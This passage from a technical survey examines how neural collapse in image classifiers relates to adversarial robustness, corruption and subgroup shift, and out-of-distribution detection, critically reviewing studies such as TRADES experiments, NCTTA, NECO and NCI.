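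The attack also destroyed the collapsed geometry. On clean training images the NC measures fell as usual, and random Gaussian noise raised them only slightly. On attacked images, grouped by their true class, NC1 stayed high and the class means did not form a simplex ETF. The measures worsened steadily as ε rose from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255.

When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class, the pattern from the clean images reappeared, with each group's mean pointing almost the same way as the clean mean of the predicted class. They call this "cluster leaping". PGD only raises the loss for the correct class, so it could instead have left the features between clusters.

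These groups were unequal in size, so they also ran targeted attacks that kept the classes balanced. They pushed every image of class 1 towards class 2, class 2 towards class 3, and so on, with the last class pushed towards class 1. All the attacks succeeded. The angles between the resulting class means matched those of a simplex ETF and NC3 went to zero, but the means had unequal lengths and NC1 did not converge. The attacked images had moved to the corners of the original simplex, where they formed looser clusters.

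Two class means are as far apart as the collapsed arrangement allows, yet a small change to an image's pixels can move its features across the gap. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 moves a CIFAR image a Euclidean distance of at most (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.7, and the feature extractor amplifies that change enough to cross the gap.

The damage occurred in the later layers. Su and colleagues built nearest-class-mean classifiers on the features of each layer, and those from the early layers still labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly, for both training and test images. In these layers, which are also the least collapsed, attacked images clustered as tightly as clean ones. But the 40% probably overstates the early layers' robustness, because PGD targeted the output of the whole network, and an attack aimed at the early-layer classifiers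 would likely succeed more often.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with its attacked version. It looks for the weights that minimise the average of

max CE(f(x + δ), y)

where the maximum runs over all changes δ within the limit ε. PGD finds an approximate maximum for every image in every epoch, and the network updates its weights on the attacked images only.

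Su and colleagues' networks reached 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and their features collapsed on both. NC1 was higher on the attacked images, so their clusters were looser. Early in training, the clean and attacked class means drifted apart as the clean clusters formed and the attacks began to succeed. Later the angle between them shrank to nearly zero, and the two sets of means formed the same simplex. The nearest-class-mean rule was then as robust on the training set as the network. Networks trained with a larger ε collapsed more on images attacked at 8/255.

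The loss probably explains the collapse. For the last layer, adversarial training is ordinary cross-entropy training on balanced classes with harder images. The unconstrained features model does not depend on the images, so its argument for collapse also applies to attacked images. The clean image is one of the allowed versions (δ = 0), so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, and a network that fits the worst versions almost perfectly must fit the clean ones too.

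Su and colleagues reported that their robust networks classified less than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and that these images did not form a simplex ETF. The gap between collapse on training images and collapse on test images was wider than under standard training. In the last stage of adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images rose while the NC2 measure on test images got worse.

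### TRADES

TRADES, another robust training method, uses the clean image and the attacked image x̄ together. Its loss is

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x̄))

The KL divergence is zero when the network gives the clean image and x̄ the same class probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities move further apart. PGD chooses x̄ to maximise this divergence, and β was 6. Only the prediction for the clean image has to match the label.

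Both terms of the loss went to almost zero, yet the networks did not collapse as they did under adversarial training.

| Training method | Fit to attacked training images | Clean training images | Attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% accuracy | collapsed | no collapse |
| Adversarial | 100% accuracy | collapsed | collapsed, with higher NC1 |
| TRADES | loss almost zero | NC measures about 10 times those of adversarial training | NC measures about 10 times those of adversarial training |

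The results were the same for both architectures, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each colour value. A tenfold difference in NC1 means clusters are only about three times as wide, so "no collapse" depends on the cut-off. However, the class means also stayed away from a simplex ETF throughout the terminal phase.

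Part of the reason may be that the two losses favour different behaviour. Suppose a network with two classes gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.7 on the attacked one. Its cross-entropy on the clean image is 0.105 and the KL divergence between its two predictions is 0.116, so its TRADES loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.116 ≈ 0.80. A network that gives 0.7 on both images has a TRADES loss of only 0.36. Under adversarial training, both networks have a loss of 0.36 because only the attacked image counts. TRADES therefore favours consistent predictions even when they are less confident, and lower confidence means smaller margins, which may slow collapse.

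This explanation must be incomplete. Once both terms are close to zero, every clean and attacked image gets a probability near 1 for the right class, just as in adversarial training. Networks with nearly the same training loss can still differ in geometry, as Zhao and colleagues' two ResNet9 runs do.

Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require neural collapse. Their evidence is good for convolutional networks, because the same experimental setup produced standard networks that collapsed but were not robust, as well as robust networks with and without collapse. They trained no vision transformers.

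### Noise, blur and snow

Ordinary corruptions also move an image's features, though no attacker chooses the direction. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, studied networks that update themselves on small batches of unlabelled test images. Without labels there are no class means, so the usual NC measures do not apply. They instead compared the features h_i of a single image with the weight vector w_j of each class:

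d_ij = ‖h_i/‖h_i‖ − w_j/‖w_j‖‖ = √(2 − 2 cos α_ij)

Here α_ij is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular. They claim that in the terminal phase each training image's distance to its own class's weight vector goes to zero, and call this sample-wise alignment collapse, or NC3+.

The supplement to *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* plots the distance over 200 epochs for a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S/16). It gives no exact values, so the distances in the table are approximate.

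| | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest distance, CIFAR-10 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Lowest distance, CIFAR-100 | about 0.6 | about 1.0 |
| Growth in the right class's score, CIFAR-10 | 37.3× | 10.7× |
| Growth in cos α | 32.3× | 4.7× |
| Growth in ‖h‖‖w‖ | 1.2× | 2.3× |

The distance fell in both networks, and fell further in the ResNet-50, but it did not come near zero. Distances of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 correspond to angles of 35, 47 and 60 degrees.

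The proof of NC3+ does not close this gap. Training with cross-entropy raises the score of the right class, ‖h‖‖w‖ cos α, either by shrinking the angle or by lengthening the vectors. The proof relies on the measured growth to argue that the change is mostly in the angle, but in the ViT the lengths contributed a good deal. The large factor for the ResNet-50 also gives little information about its final alignment. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a 32.3-fold increase means that it started below 0.031, with features almost perpendicular to the weights.

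The distance can stay above zero even under perfect collapse, because NC3 aligns the weights with the *centred* class means while this distance uses the raw features. For example, if the global mean is as long as the centred class means and perpendicular to all the weight vectors, the cosine is 1/√2 and the distance is 0.77 for every training image of a fully collapsed network. A ResNet-50's features are never negative, so its global mean cannot be zero. The distances in the table therefore cannot show which of the two networks collapsed more.

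Chen and colleagues tested corrupted images using ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. For a pre-trained network under Gaussian noise and snow, misclassified images lay much closer to the weight vector of the predicted class than to that of the true class, and the gap widened with severity. They call this misalignment the "primary driver" of the loss in accuracy.

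The finding that misclassified images lie closer to a wrong class's weight vector than to the right one mostly restates the errors rather than explaining their cause. Without biases, the network predicts the class with the largest ‖h‖‖w_j‖ cos α_j, where α_j is the angle between the image's feature vector h and the class's weight vector w_j. If the weight vectors are about equally long, this is the class whose weight vector is closest to h, so every misclassified image must be closer to a wrong one. The new information is how far the features drift, and that they drift further as the corruption gets worse.

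Both architectures lost a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. At the highest severity, the ResNet-50 got 57.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 28.6% on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted versions of CIFAR. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 33.7% under Gaussian noise to 89.0% under changed brightness. The larger ViT-B/16 got 38.9% on ImageNet-C, ranging from 22.2% under snow to 61.2% under changed brightness. In a separate run, its average fell from 70.8% at the lowest severity to 38.8% at the highest. These figures can't be used to rank the architectures, because the ResNet-50 chose between 10 or 100 classes and the ViT between 1,000.

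### Restoring alignment

Chen and colleagues also intervened with a method called NCTTA, which updates the network on each test batch so that an image's features move towards the weight vectors of a few plausible classes and away from the rest. It picks these classes by combining distance with predicted probability, since the prediction alone is often wrong under heavy corruption. NCTTA combines this alignment loss with an entropy loss, which makes predictions more confident, and with rules that filter and weight the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the highest severity.

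| Adaptation | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10-C | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.39 | 38.88 |
| New normalisation statistics | 74.03 | does not apply |
| Entropy loss only | 75.19 | 51.13 |
| Alignment loss only | 75.31 | 53.17 |
| All parts except the alignment loss | 76.55 | 52.20 |
| All parts | 78.10 | 66.50 |

Most of the ResNet-50's gain comes from changing its batch normalisation, not from alignment. Batch normalisation rescales features with averages from the training set. Replacing these with averages from the test batch is enough to recover 16.6 of the 20.7 points. Adding the alignment loss to the other parts of the method contributes 1.6 points.

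In the ViT, the alignment loss adds 14.3 points, more than half of which come from snow and frost. The unadapted network had 22% accuracy on snow. Adaptation reduced this to 4% without the alignment loss and raised it to 69% with it. Here the loss mainly prevents the adaptation from going wrong.

Pulling features back towards the classifier's weights can therefore help a transformer on corrupted images. Chen and colleagues did not compare networks with different degrees of collapse, so the experiment does not show that a network that collapsed more during training performs better on them.

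They also tested a ResNet-50 on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. After training on photographs, it classified 39.6% of the cartoons correctly without adaptation and 70.9% with NCTTA. After training on art, it classified 97.7% of the photographs correctly without adaptation. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the pair of domains, and the PACS results include no ViT for comparison.

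### Minority subgroups

A network can also fail on a rare combination of ordinary features. The Waterbirds dataset consists of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most birds in the training set appear on the matching background. The training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so a network can do well by relying on the background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, an unadapted ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on average and 70.9% on the worst group.

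Collapse seems a plausible cause of low worst-group accuracy. About 95% of the training waterbirds are on water, so if all waterbirds collapse to their class mean, birds on water largely determine where that mean lies. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and fits a new last layer on held-out images, which often raises worst-group accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* began with the hypothesis that this works because features collapse on the training set but not on the held-out set, which would let a new last layer find a wide-margin boundary.

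Their results did not support this. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 0.9% of the training images. Even after more than three times the standard number of training steps, NC1 did not approach zero. If the features do not collapse in these runs, collapse is an unlikely cause of the poor accuracy on minority groups.

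The researchers apparently computed NC1 before the network averages over positions, since they used 100,352 numbers per image (2,048 features at each of 49 positions). The averaged features that the last layer uses could be more collapsed.

They also estimated NC1 with ten random vectors, because the exact calculation needs 150 GiB of memory. They argue that the estimate gets more precise as the number of features grows, but this assumes a matrix with many sizeable eigenvalues. With two classes, Σ_B has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and their variance formula then gives a standard error of at least √(2/10), or 45% of the value. A steady fall towards zero would still be visible with this much noise, but small differences between the curves are meaningless.

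The margin explanation failed as well. Across the groups, the correlation between the smallest margin on held-out images and test accuracy was 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA. Group balance explained the gains better. When the researchers varied the ratio of minority to majority images, retraining the last layer clearly helped only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The correlation between worst-group accuracy after retraining and that of normally trained networks was 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds and 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA.

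Tighter classes may also *help* minority groups. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) proves that bringing together the features of groups with the same label narrows the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss. The last layer receives only the features, so two such groups with nearly the same features must have nearly the same loss. The paper also found that worst-group error tended to be lower when features within each class were more closely aligned.

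Full collapse would bring all the groups in a class together on the training set, but a network could achieve this by memorising the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which would not help it classify new ones. The argument that collapse improves robustness to subgroup shift therefore depends on features aligning across groups on new images, which collapse on the training set does not guarantee.

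### A fair test of CNNs against ViTs

To compare how collapse affects the stability of convolutional networks and vision transformers, researchers would have to train both on the same images, with the same pre-training, augmentation and optimiser, and test them on the same attacks or corruptions. The networks should have similar numbers of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images, since a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Researchers should compute the NC measures with the same formula, on the features entering the last layer. Within each architecture, the degree of collapse would also have to vary while clean accuracy stays about the same, because otherwise any difference in stability could come from the architecture itself.

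None of these studies does all of this. Su and colleagues held the data and the attack fixed and varied the training method, but only for CNNs. Chen and colleagues tracked alignment for both CNNs and vision transformers on the same CIFAR images, but measured accuracy under corruption on different datasets.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* comes closest to a matched comparison of the two architectures. It repeated the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments with a Swin-Tiny, a transformer with about as many parameters as a ResNet-50. The researchers pre-trained both networks on ImageNet and list the same default fine-tuning settings for them. The Swin-Tiny results matched those of the ResNet-50, including the absence of clear collapse. Since neither network clearly collapsed, the comparison cannot show whether collapse would affect their stability differently. Han and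 colleagues' collapse penalty could produce networks that differ in collapse if it worked in both architectures, but they tested it only on a ResNet-18.

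## Detecting out-of-distribution images on ViT, Swin, DeiT and ResNet

Networks that classify familiar images about equally well can differ greatly in how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested NECO, a detector they based on the geometry of neural collapse, on four networks trained on ImageNet. Its average AUROC (chance is 50%) was 94% on a ViT-B/16. It was between 77% and 81% on a SwinV2 transformer, a ResNet-50 and a DeiT, which has the same design as the ViT but was trained differently. The researchers suspect that the ViT had collapsed more than the other transformers, but they did not measure this on ImageNet, and the ViT differed from the others in several other ways.

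### Unfamiliar images at right angles

NC1 to NC4 describe only the classes a network was trained on. Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed a fifth property, NC5, for everything else. Let μ_OOD be the average feature vector of a set of OOD images. Under NC5 it becomes perpendicular to the mean μ_c of every training class, so

average over c of |⟨μ_c, μ_OOD⟩| / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖) → 0

They tracked this quantity in a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD data. It reached low values in both networks but was much lower in the ViT, which they think may explain why the ViT detected OOD images better.

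Part of that difference may come from the signs of the features rather than from what the networks learned about unfamiliar images. The formula uses the class means without subtracting the global mean. A ResNet-18's features are never negative, so two of its mean vectors can be perpendicular only if no feature is active in both. If we fill two long vectors with the absolute values of random Gaussian numbers, their cosine is about 0.64. A ViT's features can have either sign, and two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only 0.03. A ViT therefore gets close to NC5 much more easily.

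Pre-training also contributes. When Ben Ammar and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet, the measure was already 0.2 or lower at the start and fell only slightly. They attribute the low starting value to the ViT's earlier training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of images.

NC5 also concerns the average OOD image, and individual images can behave differently. Suppose the class means lie along the first axis, and two OOD images have features (5, 1) and (−5, 1). Their average, (0, 1), is perpendicular to the class means, but each image points almost entirely along the first axis. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. As evidence that it is small in practice, they show plots for the ViT on CIFAR-10, in which the training classes form separate clusters and the OOD images gather around the origin.

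### The NECO score

If training images lie in a few directions and OOD images mostly in others, the share of a feature vector that lies in the familiar directions should tell them apart. Ben Ammar and colleagues find those directions with principal component analysis, which ranks the directions of feature space by how much the training features vary along them. They keep the first d components and write P for the projection onto them. The score of an image with features h is

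‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

The ratio is 1 if the features lie entirely within the d directions and 0 if they lie entirely outside them. The final version of NECO multiplies this ratio by the largest logit, the score that the last layer gives to the predicted class.

Suppose there are three features, the first two are the components we keep, and the predicted class has the weight vector (1.2, 1.6, 0).

| Image | h | ‖Ph‖ | ‖h‖ | Ratio | Largest logit | Ratio × logit |
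|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 4, 1) | 5 | 5.10 | 0.98 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Unfamiliar A | (0.6, 0.8, 2.4) | 1 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Unfamiliar B | (1.2, 1.6, 0.2) | 2 | 2.01 | 0.995 | 4 | 4.0 |

The ratio alone detects image A, which lies mostly along the third direction. It fails to detect image B, whose feature vector points the same way as the familiar image's but is much shorter. The largest logit depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, so multiplying the ratio by this logit gives B a much lower score than the familiar image.

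Ben Ammar and colleagues include the logit for two reasons. They argue that the vector entering a transformer's last layer is not simply a set of features, so its length needs calibrating. They also note that a simplex ETF does not fit when a network has fewer features than classes.

### Results on ImageNet

The four networks had to separate ImageNet images from five OOD datasets: Textures, iNaturalist (plant and animal species), the scene collections SUN and Places365, and ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool detectors. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

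| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Ratio alone | Largest logit alone | NECO (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 83.8 | 91.5 / 33.8 | 93.0 / 33.1 | 94.1 / 27.5 |
| SwinV2-B/16 | 81.2 | 78.3 / 62.4 | 76.8 / 67.2 | 80.6 / 59.2 |
| ResNet-50 | not stated | 71.9 / 84.8 | 69.5 / 78.2 | 78.9 / 71.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 81.8 | 60.1 / 88.8 | 75.9 / 67.5 | 77.4 / 63.9 |

The three transformers are within three points of each other in accuracy, but NECO's AUROC differs by almost 17 points between the ViT and the DeiT. With the ratio alone, the gap is 31 points, and the DeiT's AUROC is not far above chance.

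The product beats both the projection and the largest logit alone on every network. Multiplying the largest logit by the projection raises AUROC by 9.4 points on the ResNet-50, 3.8 on SwinV2, 1.6 on the DeiT and 1.1 on the ViT. The projection, the part of NECO that comes from collapse, therefore helps least on the ViT, where NECO works best.

Even these gains are probably a little too high, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose d separately for each OOD dataset, taking the value that gave the lowest FPR95 on the same images they reported results for. For the ViT, this was 140 components for ImageNet-O and 490 for iNaturalist. For the DeiT, it ranged from 370 to 730, out of 768. If we keep all 768, the ratio is 1 for every image and NECO equals the largest logit. A search that includes d = 768 can hardly do worse than the largest logit, so a small gain may come from the search itself.

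In real use, nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up, so d can't be tuned on them. Ben Ammar and colleagues report that the results barely change once d is above a certain level, and they suggest choosing it without OOD data by keeping enough components to explain at least 90% of the variance in the training features. Their main results use the tuned values instead.

On the DeiT, simply using the highest class probability gave an AUROC of 79.1, above NECO's 77.4, though NECO had the lowest FPR95 of all the detectors. On the ResNet-50, two older methods, including the Mahalanobis score, did slightly better than NECO on both metrics. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean after allowing for the spread of the features.

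### Was the ViT more collapsed?

After finding that the ViT separated ID and OOD images best, Ben Ammar and colleagues hypothesised that it "exhibits more collapse than its counterparts", which they said needs further testing. The detection results are weak evidence for this hypothesis because they are what it is meant to explain. A test would need to measure NC1 or NC2 for the ViT, SwinV2 and DeiT on ImageNet.

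The ViT also led when the detector was not based on collapse and scored each image by its highest class probability. The average AUROC was then 88.3 on the ViT, 78.8 on SwinV2, 79.1 on the DeiT and 74.0 on the ResNet-50 (the paper prints 77.0 for the ResNet-50, but the mean of its five listed results is 74.0). Something about the ViT therefore made OOD images easier to detect even for a method that uses only the class probabilities. Collapse could still be the reason, but NECO's success in particular is not evidence for that.

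The ViT also received larger images, 384 × 384 pixels compared with 224 × 224 for SwinV2 and the DeiT. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the ViT processes 576 patches per image and the DeiT 196. Ben Ammar and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the ViT's better performance. They also suggest that the DeiT may have collapsed less because of distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating another. Each of these differences could affect detection with or without changing the degree of collapse.

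Having fewer features than classes also does not explain why multiplying by the logit helps. The DeiT has as many features as the ViT, but its AUROC rose by 17.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the ViT. The ResNet-50 has more features than classes, and its AUROC still rose by 7 points.

They did compare collapse on the CIFAR datasets, where the ViT had much lower values than a ResNet-18 on all their collapse measures. The ViT was also much better at detection. For models trained on CIFAR-10, NECO averaged 99.4 with the ViT and 91.3 with the ResNet-18, and for models trained on CIFAR-100 it averaged 95.4 and 79.4. But the ViT had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and the ResNet-18 had not, and the ViT was also more accurate, by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on CIFAR-100.

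Ben Ammar and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 from scratch for 150 epochs. It reached only 72.1% accuracy, and its NC5 measure was slightly higher than with pre-trained weights. Yet its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 96.0, compared with 86.6 for the ResNet-18, which had an accuracy of 95.5%. We would not expect a network that mislabels more than a quarter of its test images to be this good at telling CIFAR-10 from a very similar dataset, so the result needs repeating. If it can be replicated, the ViT's advantage on CIFAR does not depend on pre-training or accuracy.

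### The proof behind NECO

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that if NC1, NC2 and NC5 hold, there is some d, much smaller than the number of features, for which the average OOD feature vector has a NECO score of 0 and familiar images have scores above 0.

Their proof uses a lemma that two perpendicular vectors remain perpendicular after projection onto principal components, which is false in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if we keep only the first coordinate, both become 1 and their inner product is 1.

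The proof wrongly sets PPᵀ equal to the identity matrix, where P is the projection matrix. This is true only if we keep every component. P has one column per component, and the columns are perpendicular and of length 1, so PᵀP is the identity. The proof also calls the class means an orthogonal basis, but the centred class means sum to zero, so they are neither perpendicular nor linearly independent.

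The conclusion about the OOD mean still follows from a simpler argument that needs neither the lemma nor NC2. Under NC1, the training features vary only along the differences between class means, so every principal component with non-zero variance is a combination of class means. A vector perpendicular to every class mean is also perpendicular to these components, so its projection onto them is zero.

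The repaired argument covers only the components with non-zero variance, of which there are at most C − 1, or nine for CIFAR-10. NECO worked best there with d set to 40 and 100 for the ViT and 130 and 250 for the ResNet-18, so it was also using directions in which a fully collapsed network would have no variance.

On ImageNet, the argument hardly applies to the transformers. A thousand class means in 768 dimensions will normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. ViT-B and DeiT-B therefore cannot satisfy NC5 exactly unless their average OOD feature vector is zero. ResNet-50 has enough dimensions to satisfy it, but NECO works worse there. NECO's success on the ViT is an empirical result that the theorem does not explain. The spread of variance over the components might explain it better, which could be tested by examining the eigenvalue spectra.

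### Closeness to the classifier's weights

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, built a detector on a different part of the geometry. If features collapse to their class means (NC1) and the weight vectors align with those means (NC3), then the features of a training image with predicted class c satisfy

h − μ_G → λ w_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖/‖w_c‖

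They expected new images from the training classes to follow this trend partway and OOD images not to follow it. Their detector, NCI, gives an image the score

⟨h − μ_G, w_c⟩/‖h − μ_G‖ + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the cosine between the centred features and the weight vector of the predicted class, multiplied by the length of that vector. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the features, weighted by a constant α. It is included because OOD images tend to have smaller features. Liu and Qin chose α from four values using images of random noise, so they did not tune it on the OOD datasets used for testing.

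NCI is also faster than NECO because it needs no projection. On a ResNet-50, it took 6.84 milliseconds per image, about the same as computing the class probabilities, while NECO took 9.55.

Liu and Qin tested it on three ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O, NINCO and SSB-hard. The last two contain images that are especially similar to ImageNet's. Ben Ammar and colleagues also ran NECO on these five datasets with their ViT and SwinV2, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows average AUROC and FPR95.

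| Network | NECO | NCI without the length term | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.9 / 47.2 | 84.4 / 45.6 | 88.6 / 39.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.1 / 24.2 | 93.3 / 29.8 | 93.6 / 28.8 |
| SwinV2 | 81.9 / 56.6 | 78.9 / 69.7 | 81.0 / 65.8 |

Only the ResNet-50 row comes from a single set of experiments, in which Liu and Qin ran both detectors on the same network. NECO's transformer results come from Ben Ammar and colleagues' own networks, with d tuned for each dataset, so NECO's small lead over NCI on transformers means little. Liu and Qin's individual AUROCs for NCI on the ViT average 94.8 instead of 93.6, apparently because one column repeats another. The ViT scores far higher than SwinV2 with either average.

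The ViT leads SwinV2 by about 12 points of AUROC with both detectors. ImageNet accuracy does not explain this lead, because the ViT was 2.6 points more accurate than SwinV2 in Ben Ammar and colleagues' experiments but 1.8 points less accurate in Liu and Qin's (81.1% compared with 82.9%).

The ResNet-50's ranking is less stable. It was slightly behind SwinV2 in Ben Ammar and colleagues' main experiment, but nearly eight points ahead of it with NCI. The choice of OOD datasets is one reason, but the two groups' ResNet-50s also behaved very differently on the same data. On iNaturalist, the energy score, a standard detector that combines all the logits, had an AUROC of 50.9 with Ben Ammar and colleagues' ResNet-50 and 90.6 with Liu and Qin's. A difference that large suggests different training recipes, so "ResNet-50" is too broad a category to compare with "ViT".

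NCI's main advantage is that it does reasonably well everywhere. Scale, a method that enlarges each image's features before computing the energy score, beat NCI on the ResNet-50 (90.3) and narrowly on the ViT (94.1), but dropped to 76.7 on SwinV2. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Scale scored 86.0 and NCI 90.5.

### How much of NCI depends on collapse

Liu and Qin argue that NCI only requires neural collapse to have begun. Throughout the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the centred features of CIFAR-10 test images had a higher cosine with the predicted class's weight vector than those of SVHN images. By epoch 50, NCI had an AUROC of 94.4 on SVHN, compared with 91.3 for the highest class probability.

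*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* does not measure collapse in the networks it tests. As evidence that collapse is widespread, its supplement reproduces plots by Papyan and colleagues, but these cover only convolutional networks, not the ViT or SwinV2.

One comparison in the supplement suggests that the ImageNet ResNet-50 was some way from full collapse. If its features had collapsed, the centred features of an in-distribution image would sit almost exactly at λw_c, and the Euclidean distance to that point would be an excellent detection score. That distance gave an average AUROC of 75.2, compared with 83.3 for the plain cosine and 84.4 for the cosine multiplied by the length of the weight vector. The direction of the features therefore matched the collapse prediction better than their position did.

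Liu and Qin's explanation for the length term is also weak. They say training features must lie far from the origin because a simplex ETF needs space. But NC2 fixes only the relative lengths of the centred class means and the angles between them, so a simplex ETF shrunk to a tenth of its size is still a simplex ETF. Longer features for familiar images more likely come from the cross-entropy loss, which a network can lower by increasing the logit of the right class.

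The gain also depends on how length is measured. On the ResNet-50, the sum of absolute values raised the average AUROC by 4.2 points, but the Euclidean length raised it by only 1.4. If distance from the origin explained the gain, we would expect the Euclidean length to do at least as well.

### L2 normalisation

Feature length is also central to earlier work on collapse and detection, which can be summarised in opposite ways. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, for the finding that collapsed networks detect OOD images better. A second paper by the same three researchers argues that collapse destroys information a detector could use. The experiments support a version of each claim.

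L2 normalisation divides each feature vector h by its length, so the last layer receives h/‖h‖ and can separate classes only by direction. Haas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with and without this step, using 15 random initialisations for each setting, and tested detection with SVHN as the out-of-distribution images. Their detector fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's training features and scores a new image by how probable its features are under these distributions.

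Normalisation made the networks collapse sooner. After 60 epochs, most collapse measures were about ten times lower in the normalised ResNet-18s than in the unnormalised ones, and nearly all were lower than in unnormalised networks trained for 350 epochs. The normalised ResNet-18s also had a higher average AUROC after 60 epochs than the unnormalised ones after 350, and the AUROC of the worst of the 15 runs improved by 4.7 points, but their accuracy was 0.8 points lower. For the ResNet-50, 100 epochs with normalisation gave an average AUROC one point lower than 350 epochs without it, but the worst run was 2.4 points better.

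Two things changed together in these runs, so Haas and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of collapse. They took unnormalised ResNet-18s at epoch 50 and trained them for 20 more epochs, either continuing with cross-entropy or switching to a loss made up only of the collapse measures. After two epochs, the AUROC had risen by 3.8 points on average in the networks trained to collapse and by 0.8 in those kept on cross-entropy, which never gained more than 1.7. This is better evidence than a correlation, because detection improved when the researchers pushed the networks towards collapse. However, they replaced the whole loss, so the gain could also have come from removing cross-entropy.

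After about seven epochs of training on the collapse measures, detection had begun to worsen in nearly all the networks. Haas and colleagues took the 10,000 highest-scoring images, matching the number of familiar test images, and counted the SVHN images among them as false positives. This count first fell, then rose by more than 500 within the 20 epochs as the features of SVHN images also collapsed onto the class means. When they instead trained the normalised networks with cross-entropy from epoch 60 to 150, the count rose by only 54. At 350 epochs, normalised networks were slightly more accurate than unnormalised ones but considerably worse at detection.

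The relationship also depends on the stage of training. Across all 350 epochs of ordinary training, the NC2 angle measure and AUROC had a correlation of −0.89, meaning that more collapse went with better detection. Both change a great deal early in training, when the network is learning everything else too. The paper's first version, *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), reported that the correlation disappears between epochs 150 and 350. The later version instead describes a slight loss of performance from too much collapse. Both versions report that the degree of collapse in a particular network does not predict its best AUROC.

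The follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), uses the length of the features as the detection score. In ordinary training, collapse makes this length nearly the same for every image, so it is of little use for detection. With normalisation, the loss no longer depends on the length, so nothing forces the lengths to become equal. Haas and colleagues found that the variation in length fell during ordinary training and rose during training with normalisation.

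Feature vectors grow longer because the gradient is always perpendicular to them when the loss ignores their length. For example, moving a vector of length 10 by 1 at a right angle increases its length to √101 ≈ 10.05. Images whose features moved more during training ended up with longer features. The researchers interpret a long vector as a sign that the network is more familiar with the input. Using only this length, a ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 97.4 against SVHN and 88.7 against the more similar CIFAR-100.

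L2 normalisation speeds up the collapse of directions and prevents the collapse of lengths. If two images of the same class have features (6, 8) and (3, 4), normalisation turns both into (0.6, 0.8), which counts as perfect collapse, even though the original lengths are 10 and 5. A summary that describes normalisation as inducing collapse refers to the normalised features, and one that describes it as avoiding collapse refers to the original features.

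*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* finds that normalising the class scores instead of the features can cause "feature collapse", and reports better detection after adding a loss term that makes training sensitive to distances between features. Haas and colleagues trained only convolutional networks, all on CIFAR-10, so their results do not show whether L2 normalisation would help a ViT or narrow its lead over SwinV2 and the DeiT.

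## What flat and steep eigenvalue spectra say about out-of-distribution separation

The NECO detector of Ben Ammar and colleagues works if familiar images vary mostly along a few directions of the feature space and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images do not. The eigenvalue spectrum shows how many directions the familiar images use. The evidence does not support a simple rule that a steep spectrum makes OOD images easy to detect and a flat one makes them hard to detect. When there are more classes than feature dimensions, a perfectly collapsed network can have the same flat spectrum as a network that has learned nothing. In some networks, a steep spectrum makes OOD images harder to detect.

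### Participation ratio and slope

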